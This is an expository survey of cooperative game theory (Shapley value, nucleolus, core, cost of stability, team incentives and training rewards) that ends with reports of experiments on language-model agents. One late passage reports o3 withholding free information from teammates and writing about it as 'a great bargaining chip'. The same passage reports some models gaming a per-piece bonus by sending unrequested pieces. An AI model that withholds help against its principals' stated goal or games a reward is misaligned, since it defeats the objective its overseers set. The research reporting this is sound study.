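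The nucleolus also lacks Young's property. Suppose A finds a sideline worth 4 a year, which it can run alone or with B but has to give up if it works with C. A is then worth 14 and AB 54, and the other worths stay the same. B still adds the same amount to every group, so its Shapley value stays at 38.3, but its share under the nucleolus rises from 42.5 to 43.5. If A loses the sideline, B's share falls back to 42.5, even though B's contributions have not changed. Young also cites an example by Nimrod Megiddo in which only the grand coalition's worth rises, yet the nucleolus cuts a member's share.

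The first two rules are easy to compute. For twenty agents, equal surplus division needs only 21 worths, while the exact Shapley value and the nucleolus can depend on all 1,048,575. Given a table of the worths, a computer can find the Shapley values with about ten million subtractions. Finding the nucleolus requires solving a series of optimization problems, each with a constraint for nearly every coalition.

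For larger groups, *Split-Merge Dynamics for Shapley-Fair Coalition Formation* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute, meaning no known method is fast in every case, and suggests averaging each agent's contribution over a random sample of orders. Sampling a thousand orders of twenty agents requires computing at most about 19,000 coalition worths. The error depends on how much an agent's contribution varies between orders. For A, a thousand orders would give a standard error of about 0.2.

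Errors in the worths also matter, and their effect depends on the rule. If B and C could earn 86 together instead of 80, A's share would fall by 2 under the Shapley value and by 3 under the nucleolus, while the shares under the first two rules would stay the same. An analyst who trusts only the stand-alone figures and the total has a practical reason to prefer equal surplus division, as long as no pair could earn more on its own than its members receive under that division.

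## Checking that no smaller group would do better by leaving

An arrangement can meet all three conditions and still break up. The three-firm game with an equal split meets them, but B and C get only 66.7 between them and could earn 80 as a pair. If they leave and split the 80 equally, each gets 40, while A goes back to earning 10. Individual rationality applies to single agents and group rationality to all the agents together, so neither covers the groups in between.

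### The core

A payoff vector belongs to the core if it shares out everything and gives every coalition at least its worth:

x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

Serrano traces the idea to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 of "final settlements" that no group could upset. Donald Gillies brought it into game theory in 1959.

With three firms, each pair's demand puts a ceiling on the third firm's share. A and B need at least 50 between them, so C can have at most 50. In the same way, B can have at most 50 and A at most 20. The core therefore contains every division of the 100 that gives A between 10 and 20 and gives neither B nor C more than 50. Here are the four rules from the previous section, with what each pair would receive:

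| Rule | AB (needs 50) | AC (needs 50) | BC (needs 80) | In the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | no |
| Stand-alone worth plus an equal share of the gain | 56.7 | 66.7 | 76.7 | no |
| Shapley value | 56.7 | 61.7 | 81.7 | yes |
| Nucleolus | 57.5 | 57.5 | 85 | yes |

The first two rules fail because they give A more than 20. The Shapley value passes here, but it doesn't always. In the glove example, it gives the right glove's owner and either of the others a total of 5 dollars, but those two could earn 6 by selling a pair.

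### A game with no stable division

Now suppose A develops a product that raises the value of AB and AC to 70 each. BC is still worth 80, ABC 100, and the single firms 10, 20 and 30. The game is still superadditive, although adding C to AB now creates no extra value (70 + 30 = 100). Imputations still exist, and the firms still have a surplus of 40 to bargain over.

The pairs now demand 70 + 70 + 80 = 220 in total. Each firm belongs to two pairs, so this total counts each firm's payoff twice, and the firms need 110 to satisfy every pair. They have only 100, so some pair could do better by leaving, whatever division the firms choose. A's improvement has therefore emptied the core, even though it did not lower the worth of any coalition.

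*Coalitional Games for Transmitter Cooperation in MIMO Multiple Access Channels* (2012) describes such games as oscillating. The firms could go round in a circle like this:

1. B and C work together and take 40 each. A earns 10 alone.
2. A offers B 45 out of the 70 they could earn together. B accepts, A keeps 25, and C is left with 30.
3. C offers A 32 out of their 70. A accepts, C keeps 38, and B is left with 20.
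4. B offers C 40 out of their 80. C accepts, B keeps 40, and the firms are back where they started.

Every agent who moves gains. Forming a smaller coalition wouldn't help either, because the best partition also earns 100, and no partition is stable when the core of the superadditive cover is empty.

The core can be empty even in very simple games. *On optimal partitions, individual values and cooperative games* (2015) gives an example with three identical agents who earn nothing alone, ¾ in pairs and 1 all together. Giving every pair at least ¾ would take 9/8 in total, more than the 1 available. In general, three identical agents can have a stable division only if a pair earns at most two thirds of what all three earn together. In Maschler's lunch example a pair earns 8 and all three earn 9, so that game's core is empty too.

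### The Bondareva–Shapley theorem

The argument about the pairs extends to any number of agents. Weights λ_S ≥ 0 on the coalitions S are called balanced if, for every agent, the weights of the coalitions it belongs to add up to 1. A weight of ½ on each pair of firms is balanced, because each firm belongs to two pairs. A weight of 1 on each block of a partition is also balanced, because each firm belongs to one block.

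The theorem says that the core is nonempty exactly when

Σ λ_S v(S) ≤ v(N) for every set of balanced weights.

For three firms, it is enough to check five sets of weights, because all the others are mixtures of these and the grand coalition:

| Coalitions with positive weight | Weight of each | Weighted sum, original worths | Weighted sum, AB and AC worth 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 60 | 60 |
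| AB, C | 1 | 80 | 100 |
| AC, B | 1 | 70 | 90 |
| BC, A | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| AB, AC, BC | ½ | 90 | 110 |

None of the sums may exceed 100. The first four rows check that the grand coalition is worth at least as much as any partition, the condition called cohesiveness in section three. Every superadditive game satisfies it. The last row is the extra condition needed for the core to be non-empty.

One half of the proof is short. If x is in the core, then every v(S) is at most x(S), so the weighted sum of the worths is at most the weighted sum of the payoffs. Each agent's payoff has a total weight of 1 in the second sum, so that sum equals x(N) = v(N).

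The other half uses linear programming, the study of how to minimize or maximize a sum under conditions that are themselves sums. Consider the cheapest way to satisfy every coalition:

minimize x(N), subject to x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

The core is nonempty exactly when the smallest total payoff that gives every coalition S at least v(S) is v(N). Finding this total is a linear program, and a linear program and its dual have the same optimal value when both have solutions. The dual here is to choose balanced weights λ_S that maximize Σ λ_S v(S). So if no balanced weights give more than v(N), the smallest total payoff is at most v(N), and a core division exists.

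For the original three firms, the smallest total payoff that meets the smaller coalitions' demands is 90, with payoffs of 10, 40 and 40, so the firms have 10 to spare. With the changed worths, it is 110, with payoffs of 30, 40 and 40. The dual weights measure how much each demand affects this total. BC has a weight of ½, so raising its worth by 1 raises the total by ½.

Olga Bondareva published the theorem in 1963, and Shapley found it independently in *On balanced sets and cores* (1967). According to *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025), Bondareva used linear programming and Shapley used the geometry of convex cones. Serrano notes that when agents can't transfer payoff, Herbert Scarf's version of the condition still guarantees a core, but a core can also exist when that condition fails.

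### Games that always have a core

Serrano suggests thinking of the weights as shares of time. With a weight of ½ on each pair, each pair works together for half the year, so each firm divides its year equally between the other two. If the pairs earn in proportion to their time, the total is 35 + 35 + 40 = 110. If the firms can divide their year like this under one agreement, the grand coalition is worth at least 110 and its core is not empty. An empty core therefore means that the firms earn less as a single group than they would by dividing their time among smaller groups, if they could.

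*Characterization of games with non-empty core and games with coalition structures*, a set of lecture notes, proves that a market game has a non-empty core if its traders start with fixed amounts of goods, can trade them freely, and value each further unit no more than the last. The proof gives each coalition S a fraction λ_S of each member's goods. These fractions add up to 1 for each trader, so nobody needs more goods than they have. Each trader ends up with a weighted average of the bundles it would get in its coalitions. Because further units are worth no more than earlier ones, this average bundle is worth at least the weighted average of the bundles' values. The grand coalition's value is therefore at least the weighted sum of the coalitions' values, for any balanced weights.

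Convexity is another condition that guarantees a core. A game is convex if, for any two coalitions, including ones that share members,

v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

If S and T have no member in common, the convexity condition reduces to superadditivity. A game is convex exactly when each agent adds at least as much by joining a larger group as by joining any smaller group inside it. Shapley's *Cores of convex games* (1971) describes this as an incentive to join that increases as the coalition grows.

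We can find a core division in a convex game by having the agents join one at a time, in any order, and giving each one the value it adds. These shares add up to v(N). For any coalition S, each member joins a group that contains all the members of S who came earlier, and perhaps some outsiders. By convexity, it adds at least as much as it would have added to those earlier members alone. These lower bounds add up to v(S), so S receives at least v(S).

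Shapley (1965) showed in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* that the Shapley value of a convex game is the center of gravity of the core's corners. The corners are the divisions that result when players join in different orders, and each counts once for every order that produces it. The Shapley value of a convex game is therefore stable, meaning no smaller group would do better by leaving.

The original three-firm game has a core but is not convex, because C adds 60 to B alone and only 50 to A and B together. If the firms join in the order B, A, C and each receives what it adds, B gets 20, A gets 30 and C gets 50, and B and C would do better as a pair. The game would be convex if AB were worth between 30 and 40. Every convex game has a core, but a game that is not convex may or may not have one.

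### Keeping the firms together anyway

When the core is empty, keeping all the agents together requires changing how much the coalitions can earn. With AB and AC each worth 70 million dollars a year, the simplest way is to add 10 million to what the three firms earn together. An outsider who benefits from the merger, such as a large customer, could pay them that amount each year on condition that none of them leaves. They would then have 110 million to share, and giving A 30 million and B and C 40 million each would match what every pair could earn on its own.

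In *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*, Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009) define the cost of stability as the smallest outside payment that leaves no group better off leaving. It equals the linear program's minimum total minus v(N), or zero if the core isn't empty. In a superadditive game with n agents, it is at most (√n − 1) × v(N), which for 100 agents is nine times the grand coalition's worth. They show that this bound can't be lowered much for large groups.

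A superadditive game can need a subsidy larger than v(N) to keep every group from leaving. Suppose seven agents form seven teams of three, so that each agent is on three teams and any two teams share a member. A coalition earns 1 if it contains a whole team and 0 otherwise. No two separate coalitions can both earn 1, so the game is superadditive. Each team must be paid at least 1 to stay, and adding up these seven requirements counts each agent's pay three times, so the agents need 7/3 in total. Together they earn only 1, so the subsidy has to be 4/3. If the agents in a superadditive game are interchangeable, the subsidy is never more than v(N), because paying each agent twice its equal share of v(N) always satisfies every group.

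Without a sponsor, the firms can only share 100, so the pairs cannot all get what they could earn on their own. Let ε be the largest shortfall that any coalition has to accept. The pairs' shares must then add up to at least 220 − 3ε. They total 200, because each firm is in two pairs, so ε is at least 6.67. When ε is 6.67, the only possible division gives 26.7 to A and 36.7 each to B and C. The set of divisions with the smallest possible ε is called the least core.

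| Remedy | A | B | C | Total | What each pair gives up by staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy of 10 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 110 | nothing |
| Shortfall of 6.67 | 26.7 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 100 | 6.67 |

A shortfall of 6.67 is tolerable if leaving costs a pair at least that much. According to the lecture notes, forming a new coalition has its own costs, so it may not be worth doing for a small gain. The notes also describe a version that allows a fixed shortfall per member instead of per coalition. For the firms, this comes to 3.33 each and gives the same division, but it allows larger groups a larger total shortfall.

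The same calculation is useful when the core isn't empty. With the original worths, the smallest ε is −5. The firms can therefore choose a division under which no smaller group would gain by leaving, even if their estimates of what each such group can earn on its own are up to 5 too low.

If a pair of firms would do better by leaving, the firms can agree to charge any pair that quits 6.67. *Coalitional Games for Transmitter Cooperation in MIMO Multiple Access Channels* proposes a similar penalty for devices that send signals to a shared receiver. The receiver refuses to decode a breakaway group's signals at the higher rate, and the least core determines the size of the penalty. If the charge keeps every group from leaving, nobody has to pay it.

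The exit fee can also be too large. Suppose any firm or pair that leaves has to pay 20. The division (40, 10, 50) is then stable, because B would have nothing left if it quit alone, and no pair can earn over 20 more than it receives now. But B gets only 10, and it would have earned 20 if it had never joined. A firm should therefore sign such a contract only if it also fixes the shares, or at least exempts any firm that leaves on its own.

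Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and colleagues (2026), in *On the closest balanced game*, allow a different reduction for each coalition. Among the reductions that make a core possible, they choose those with the smallest sum of squares, which an algorithm can find for 20 agents in a few seconds. For the three firms, this again means 6.67 for each pair. Their simulations suggest that with many agents this usually leaves only one division, which also settles the bargaining.

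In their own example, though, the four companies shouldn't all merge, so they don't need a remedy for an empty core. The companies are worth 32, 25, 27 and 16 alone and 100 all together, and the core is empty. But companies 2, 3 and 4 are worth 88 as a trio, so if company 1 stays out, the four earn 120 between them. The payoffs 32, 30, 36 and 22 then give every coalition at least its worth. It makes sense to look for the best partition before paying anyone to stay in a worse one.

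### How the test grows with the number of agents

Checking a proposed division means comparing x(S) with v(S) for every coalition S, about a million comparisons for twenty agents. Finding whether any stable division exists means solving the linear program. For twenty agents, the program has only twenty unknowns but about a million conditions, one per coalition, which computers can handle. For forty agents, it would have about a trillion conditions.

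Listing the balanced weights is a much worse approach. Laplace Mermoud and Popoli (2024), in *Combinatorics on Social Configurations*, report how many minimal balanced collections there are, meaning sets of coalitions like the rows of the table above, with the grand coalition included as one more:

| Agents | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal balanced collections | 6 | 42 | 1,292 | 200,214 | 132,422,036 |

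Nobody has listed all the minimal balanced collections for eight agents. *Enumerating Minimal Balanced Collections* (Bludov and Zuev, 2025) proves that the number for n agents approaches 2^(n² − n + 1) / n! as n grows, or around 10⁹⁶ for twenty agents. The Bondareva–Shapley theorem is therefore most useful for proofs, and for showing in one line that a particular game has no core.

Many applications are small enough to solve exactly. *The NTU Partitioned Matching Game for International Kidney Exchange Programs* (2024) treats each country as one player. There are usually three to eight countries, so at most 255 coalitions need checking, however many patients take part.

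For larger groups, an analyst needs a short description of the game. *Complexity of constructing solutions in the core based on synergies among coalitions* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2006) lists only the coalitions that create value beyond what their parts could earn. Checking a division against these coalitions is enough. Any other coalition can earn only what it would by splitting into listed ones, so if it would gain by leaving, at least one of those would too. The list could also come from records of which groups have worked together before and what they earned. The check would then ensure that no group has a reason to go back to an old arrangement.

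Deciding whether a stable division exists is still hard in general (NP-complete) in this form. The hard part is computing v(N), so the problem becomes easy if v(N) is already known or the game is convex. *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set* (2008) covers games in which a coalition's worth is the sum of values attached to pairs of its members. In these games, even checking a single proposed division is hard in general, although one coalition that would gain by leaving is enough to reject it.

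The usual solution is to sample coalitions. Gemp, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling*, start from an equal split, then pick coalitions and adjust the payoffs as they go. For the original three firms, the equal split leaves B and C together short by 13.3. Their simplest method gives B and C 6.7 more each, then takes 4.4 from every firm to bring the total back to 100. B and C are now short by 8.9, and each further round removes a third of the remaining shortfall, so the division approaches (20, 40, 40).

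If only one coalition out of the million would gain by leaving, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including it. The agents have a similar problem. If a computer would need years to find such a group, its members may never discover it themselves unless they already know each other well, as people in a company's sales department do. Checking natural groups first, such as departments, neighbors and former partners, is probably more useful than taking a larger random sample.

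### Is the core a good prediction?

Serrano presents the core as the natural prediction when any group can get together freely. A bargaining model by Motty Perry and Philip Reny supports this. In the model, any agent can propose a coalition and its payoffs at any moment, and the coalition leaves if all its members accept. If the game and all its smaller versions have nonempty cores, the outcomes of a natural class of equilibria are exactly the core divisions. Gemp and colleagues cite behavioral studies in which the core was better than the Shapley value at predicting how people divided payments.

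The most common objection to this test is that the core can be empty, in which case the test, read literally, predicts that no division will last. Yet groups with an empty core, or with a division outside it, often stay together. *The multi-port berth allocation problem with speed optimization* (2020), a shipping application, treats core divisions as the most attractive but allows that all the players may keep cooperating without one. Some of these groups stay together because their members would lose something by leaving, and v should include those losses if the analyst can measure them.

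Another explanation is that agents look further ahead than the core assumes. A coalition counts as dissatisfied if it could earn more by leaving, even if its new arrangement would soon collapse. In the circle of offers above, B left C to raise its share from 40 to 45, dropped to 20 when A left, and ended up with 40 again. If B had foreseen this, it might have stayed. Anyone who uses the core to predict a breakup should therefore also check whether the group that leaves would hold together.

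The core can also be too large to narrow the outcome much. In the original game, it allows B anything from 30 to 50, which rules out the equal split but leaves many other divisions possible. This is less of a problem in large markets. Serrano cites a theorem by Gerard Debreu and Herbert Scarf, which shows that as more copies of each trader join an exchange economy, the core shrinks until only competitive market outcomes remain.

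But that shrinking produces extreme predictions. With one right glove and two left ones, the only core division gives all 6 dollars to the owner of the right glove. If one of the left gloves is lost, every split of the 6 dollars is in the core. With 1,000 right gloves and 1,001 left ones, the core still gives the owners of left gloves nothing. A real market of that size with one spare glove would hardly work like that, since the owners of left gloves would have a strong reason to agree on a price among themselves. The core tests whether any group would gain by leaving a given division, but it doesn't model how groups organize to bargain for a better one.

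## Setting individual rewards that serve a shared objective

Agents stay together if the terms are such that no group of them would gain by leaving, but those terms don't guarantee that the agents work well. Whoever sets up a coalition usually has a system-level objective, which is one measure of how well all the agents perform together, such as total profit or the number of finished tasks. Each agent acts on its own reward, which may not rise when the system-level objective does.

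### One owner or several

Suppose one investor owns A, B and C, and coordination costs 8 million dollars a year per pair. The investor joins B with C, leaves A alone and earns 82 million a year. How that money is divided among the firms makes no difference, because the investor receives all of it. Similarly, a company's warehouse robots can't leave and have no use for money, so the company only has to find the best teams. If the firms have separate owners, the same grouping also needs a division of the money that gives A 10 million and B and C between 32 and 40 million each.

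Many groups fall between these cases. If the investor pays each manager a share of that manager's own profit, the managers may compete for the same customers and lower the total profit. So even a single owner has to set individual rewards when the agents respond to them. Designers of AI systems often face this problem, because they have one objective for the whole system but train each agent on its own reward or give it its own payoff.

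### When nobody can observe effort

The two farmers worked less after they merged and split their output equally, and a contract that fixed their effort solved the problem. Such a contract is useless if nobody can check how hard each farmer works. The economist Bengt Holmström studied this situation in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982).

Suppose three agents produce a joint output equal to the sum of their efforts, and an effort of e costs an agent e²/2. The marginal output of effort is 1 and its marginal cost is e, so the surplus, output minus the cost of effort, is largest when each agent's effort is 1. Output is then 3 and effort costs 1.5 in total, so the surplus is 1.5. But if the agents share the output equally, each receives only a third of the output it adds, so each chooses an effort of 1/3. Output falls to 1, the total cost of effort falls to 1/6, and the surplus falls to about 0.83.

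Changing the shares doesn't solve the problem. Holmström proved that if the agents can observe only the output, no rule that always shares out exactly what they produce makes the best efforts an equilibrium. For these three agents the proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose everybody chooses an effort of 1, and one agent considers cutting its effort to 0.9. It would save 0.5 − 0.405 = 0.095, and output would fall from 3 to 2.9.
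2. To deter the agent, the rule has to pay it at least 0.095 less when output is 2.9.
3. Nobody can tell who slacked, so the rule has to deter all three agents in the same way. Their payments must fall by at least 0.285 in total.
4. The payments always add up to the output, so they fall by exactly 0.1. At least one agent therefore gains by slacking.

The loss grows with the size of the team. With n agents and equal shares, the team nets 1 − 1/(2n), while the best possible total is n/2. Ten agents would net 0.95 out of a possible 5. The worth of such a team should reflect the effort its members will actually make. In the example, an agent that could produce and sell its output alone would net 0.5, compared with 0.28 in the team of three, so joining on equal shares would not be individually rational.

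Paying every agent the whole output restores the right effort, because each agent then gains 1 from an extra unit. But it costs 9 when the output is only 3. An outsider can make up the difference if each agent pays an entry fee of 2 in advance:

| Rule | Effort of each agent | Output | Paid to the agents, after fees | Output minus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
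| Whole output to each agent | 1 | 3 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Whole output to each agent, with a fee of 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

The fee works because the agents no longer always share out everything they produce. If output falls to 2.9, the outsider has 8.9 from the fees and the output, pays out 8.7, and keeps 0.2. The arrangement is therefore group rational only while everybody works. The threat of this loss keeps the agents working, but it also gives the outsider a reason to want one of them to slack. An agent that cuts its effort to 0.9 loses only 0.005, so the outsider could bribe it with 0.01 and earn 0.2. If output also depends on luck, every agent bears the full effect of a bad year.

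### Rewards that nobody has to pay

Unless an outsider adds money, the payments to a coalition's members can't total more than v(N). Training rewards have no such limit. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts an agent's behavior to increase a number that the designer computes. Nobody has to fund this number, so the designer can reward each of the three agents with the whole output of 3 without charging an entry fee.

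The simplest choice is the team reward, which gives every agent the value of the system-level objective. An agent can then raise its reward only by raising the objective. In a large team, however, an agent's own effect on the reward is hard to detect. Suppose 100 agents each produce an independent random output with a standard deviation of 1, and the objective is the sum. The sum has a standard deviation of 10. If a better action raises an agent's average output by 1, the agent needs about 800 trials of each action before the difference in average reward is twice its standard error. If it could observe its own output, it would need about 8.

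The researchers David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed a solution in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001). They called it the wonderful life utility, after the film in which a man sees what his town would be like if he had never lived. Later work usually calls it the difference reward:

D_i = G(z) − G(z without i),

where z is what all the agents do and G is the system-level objective. To calculate the second term, the designer removes agent i, or replaces its action with a fixed default, and leaves the other agents' actions as they are.

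The second term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so when agent i changes its action and the others keep theirs, D_i changes by exactly as much as G. The subtraction also removes most of the noise that the other agents cause. In the example with 100 agents, D_i is agent i's own output, so 8 trials are enough.

For the original three firms, the difference rewards are 100 − 80 = 20 for A, 100 − 50 = 50 for B and 100 − 50 = 50 for C. These are also the most that each firm can get in any core division. They add up to 120, so the firms couldn't pay them out of their 100. The subsidy in Myerson and Satterthwaite's trading problem arises for the same reason, because getting honest answers there required giving each side the whole gain from trade.

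Difference rewards have limits even in training. The designer has to know what the system would have achieved without the agent, which usually requires a simulation or a good model. Holmström's agents could not use them, because they saw only the total output. The rewards also don't help agents that have to change together. Suppose two robots achieve 6 if both follow an old plan, 10 if both follow a new one and 0 if they follow different plans. A robot that switches alone lowers the objective by 6, and its difference reward falls by 6 too. Both may therefore keep the old plan.

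### Shapley values as training rewards

Many researchers in multi-agent learning use Shapley values instead. For the firms, the three kinds of reward compare as follows:

| Reward | A | B | C | Sum | Worths needed | Always rises and falls with the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 1 | yes |
| Difference reward | 20 | 50 | 50 | 120 | 4 | yes |
| Shapley value | 18.3 | 38.3 | 43.3 | 100 | 7 | no |

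The Shapley value can reward an agent for harming the system because it also counts the agent's contribution to coalitions that never form. Suppose A again has the sideline worth 4 a year, which it can run alone or with B but not with C, and keeping the sideline available costs the full merger 3, so ABC earns 97. A's difference reward falls from 20 to 17, but its Shapley value rises from 18.3 to 19.3, so an agent trained on its Shapley value would learn to keep the sideline.

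The Shapley value has the advantage that its shares add up to the total, which matters when somebody has to pay them but is optional in training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, study teams in which the designer trains only some of the agents and the others are unfamiliar. They build the requirements behind the Shapley value into the learning algorithm instead of computing coalition worths, so that each agent's reward is the team's reward minus the part already credited to the others. They also test a version that drops the requirement that the shares add up, which leads to the Banzhaf index. This index gives each agent its average contribution over all groups it could join, with equal weight on every group. For the firms, it gives 20, 40 and 45, a total of 105. Both versions improved learning in simulated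 games, and in some settings dropping a requirement gave better results.

### Whether superadditivity is a harmless assumption

Wang and colleagues restrict their theory to superadditive games, as the same group did in an earlier paper, *Shapley Machine* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Both papers argue that this loses no generality because one can replace any game with its superadditive cover.

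Every game has a superadditive cover, but the cover is a different game. If coordination costs 8 per pair and the task forces all three firms to act as one team, they earn 76, although the cover assigns them 82. A's difference reward is then 76 − 72 = 4. In the cover it is 82 − 72 = 10, exactly what A earns alone. The difference of 6 is the loss from including A, which a designer who works with the cover can't see. Assuming superadditivity is harmless only if the agents can split up during the task and their results add up.

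The papers also lose generality in another way. They describe a game by the extra value k_C that each coalition C creates beyond what the smaller groups inside it create. For a pair, this is the pair's worth minus the worths of its members, which gives 20 for AB, 10 for AC and 30 for BC. For all three firms,

k_ABC = 100 − 50 − 50 − 80 + 10 + 20 + 30 = −20.

Both papers state that every k_C is at least 0 in a superadditive game. This is false, because the three-firm game is superadditive and has a k_C of −20. Wang and colleagues illustrate the claim with two agents, where it is true. The converse is also true, because a game with no negative k_C is always superadditive. Such a game is also convex, so it always has a core. The theory therefore covers a much narrower class of games than the papers suggest, and it leaves out teams whose members partly duplicate each other's work. The test results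 don't depend on the claim about k_C, because they measure how well the algorithms learn.

### Training a team of language models

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, designed a training reward for language models that answer a question one after another. The model that answers last gives the team's answer. Agent i's reward is

−(cost of i's answer) + (ρ/n) × C − (a penalty if C is below a target B) + γ × (c_i/B) × C,

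where C is the score of the team's answer, c_i is the score of agent i's own answer, n is the number of agents, and ρ and γ are constants that the designer chooses. The first three terms come from the public goods game, in which each player pays for its own contribution and everybody shares the benefit. The last term is a bonus for good answers by agents in successful teams.

Liang and colleagues prove that when ρ, γ and the penalty are large enough, the game has a unique equilibrium in which every agent contributes and the team reaches its target. One of their conditions is that ρ/n, each agent's share of an extra unit of output, exceeds the most that unit could cost the agent. In an ordinary public goods game where contributions add up, this condition alone would remove any reason to free-ride. The scheme works because nobody has to fund the reward, which is also why paying every agent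 the whole output works.

They tested the method on teams of three small models, SmolLM2-1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Each model saw only the answer just before its own. These are the percentages of correct answers on grade-school mathematics problems and on general knowledge questions:

| Team or model | Mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Three different models, without the method | 79 | 72 |
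| Three different models, with the method | 93 | 78 |
| Three copies of Qwen3-8B, without the method | 77 | 71 |
| Three copies of Qwen3-8B, with the method | 94 | 78 |
| Best single model, with worked examples in its prompt | 92 | 70 |

On mathematics, the method mostly recovered the accuracy the models had lost by working as a team, since one Qwen3-8B alone scored 92%. The gain over a single model was larger on general knowledge. The comparison favors the teams, because the single models were given better prompts but no training. The order in which the models answered also mattered. When the smallest model answered last, accuracy on mathematics was only 66% or 71%, depending on the order of the other two, because no later model could correct its mistakes.

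### Agents that share an objective and still withhold help

Instead of training agents on a reward, a designer can tell them the objective. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether language models then act on it when helping costs nothing. They put ten copies of one model into a simulated company for 20 rounds. The company had 100 pieces of information, each held by one agent at the start. Every task required four pieces and earned $10,000 for the agent that finished it. Agents could ask each other for pieces and send copies for free. All of them were told to maximize total revenue, but sending a piece added nothing to the sender's own revenue.

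A simple program that always asks, sends and submits finished 204 tasks. The researchers ran eight models from 2025 five times each and compared them with this program. They then automated half of the exchange. In one version, a program made all the requests and the agents only had to answer them. In the other, a program answered every request and the agents had to ask and submit. These are the results for five of the models, as percentages of the 204 tasks:

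| Model | Agents do everything | Program makes the requests | Program answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |

OpenAI's o3 performed almost perfectly when a program answered its requests, so it understood the task. But it failed when other agents depended on it to send information. In 39.3% of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and one note called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote such notes.

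Yadav and colleagues give the same explanation for o3-mini, but it fits less well. In the ordinary version, o3-mini answered 94.6% of the requests it received. Automating the requests should only have helped, yet its output fell by about two thirds. The many automatic requests may have confused the agents or changed how they behaved. The finding that capability doesn't predict cooperation is also tentative, because a moderate relationship could easily go undetected in a sample of eight models.

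Telling the agents the best policy in three steps (ask for what you need, send what others ask for, submit at once) raised GPT-5-mini's output by 99% and o3's by 83%. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent raised o3's output by 191%, from 34 tasks to about 100. The bonus made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were already sending what others asked for.

The bonus came from outside the system, like a training reward. If the company had to pay it, the bonuses could reach 900,000 dollars, because each of the 100 pieces can go to nine other agents. The extra 66 tasks that o3 finished brought in only about 656,000. Some models also started sending pieces that nobody had asked for and earned the same bonus for them. A difference reward would avoid that problem, because it credits an agent for a piece only if the piece helps somebody finish a task.

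### Agents that serve themselves

Other experiments tell each agent to pursue its own payoff and then change the rules. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four social dilemmas, games where everybody does better if all cooperate but each player gains by not cooperating. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's version, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

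The players can change this with a contract that makes a lone defector pay the other player 1.5. Against a cooperator, a player now gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. Against a defector, it gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is always better, and if both cooperate, no money changes hands. The contract needs no outside funding because the players can tell who defected, which Holmström's agents can't do.

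Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with three other mechanisms. In repeated play, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. With reputation, players change partners but can see how a new partner behaved before. With mediation, players can let a neutral program choose for them, using rules everyone knows in advance. The models themselves proposed and voted on the contracts and the mediators' rules.

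The table shows average payoffs across all four games, on a scale where 0 means that everybody defects and 1 means that everybody cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs gradually replaced the others:

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After better models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 0.23 | – |
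| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. Mutual cooperation can provably be an equilibrium under nearly all of these mechanisms, so theory doesn't explain the large differences between the mechanisms. Cooperation can still fail because it is also an equilibrium for everybody to defect and reject every contract. The gap between contracts and mediation comes largely from GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which often failed to use the mediator even when doing so was in their interest.

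The averages also don't show how the gains were divided. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 1.14, more than it would if everybody simply cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.56. Both earned more than they would if everybody defected, but a contract that produces cooperation can still divide the gains very unevenly.

### Negotiating shares by contribution

In *Shapley-Coop*, Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to get language models to divide gains according to what each contributed. Agents first discuss whether their planned actions help or harm the others and offer compensation. After the task, they estimate their contributions and negotiate the final shares. In a simple example, one agent loses 1 by pulling a lever so that the other can leave through a door and earn 10. Neither earns anything without the other, so the Shapley value gives each half of the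 net gain of 9. The agent that leaves therefore transfers 5.5 to the other, which covers the loss of 1 and leaves each with 4.5.

In a harder test, four heroes have ten turns to defeat a monster. A hero earns 2 points for an attack but only 0.5 for healing a teammate or for drawing the monster's attacks. The team's reward depends on how many heroes survive and how quickly they win, so individual points and team success conflict. The researchers compared the full method with ordinary negotiation in nine games per method, three at each level of difficulty.

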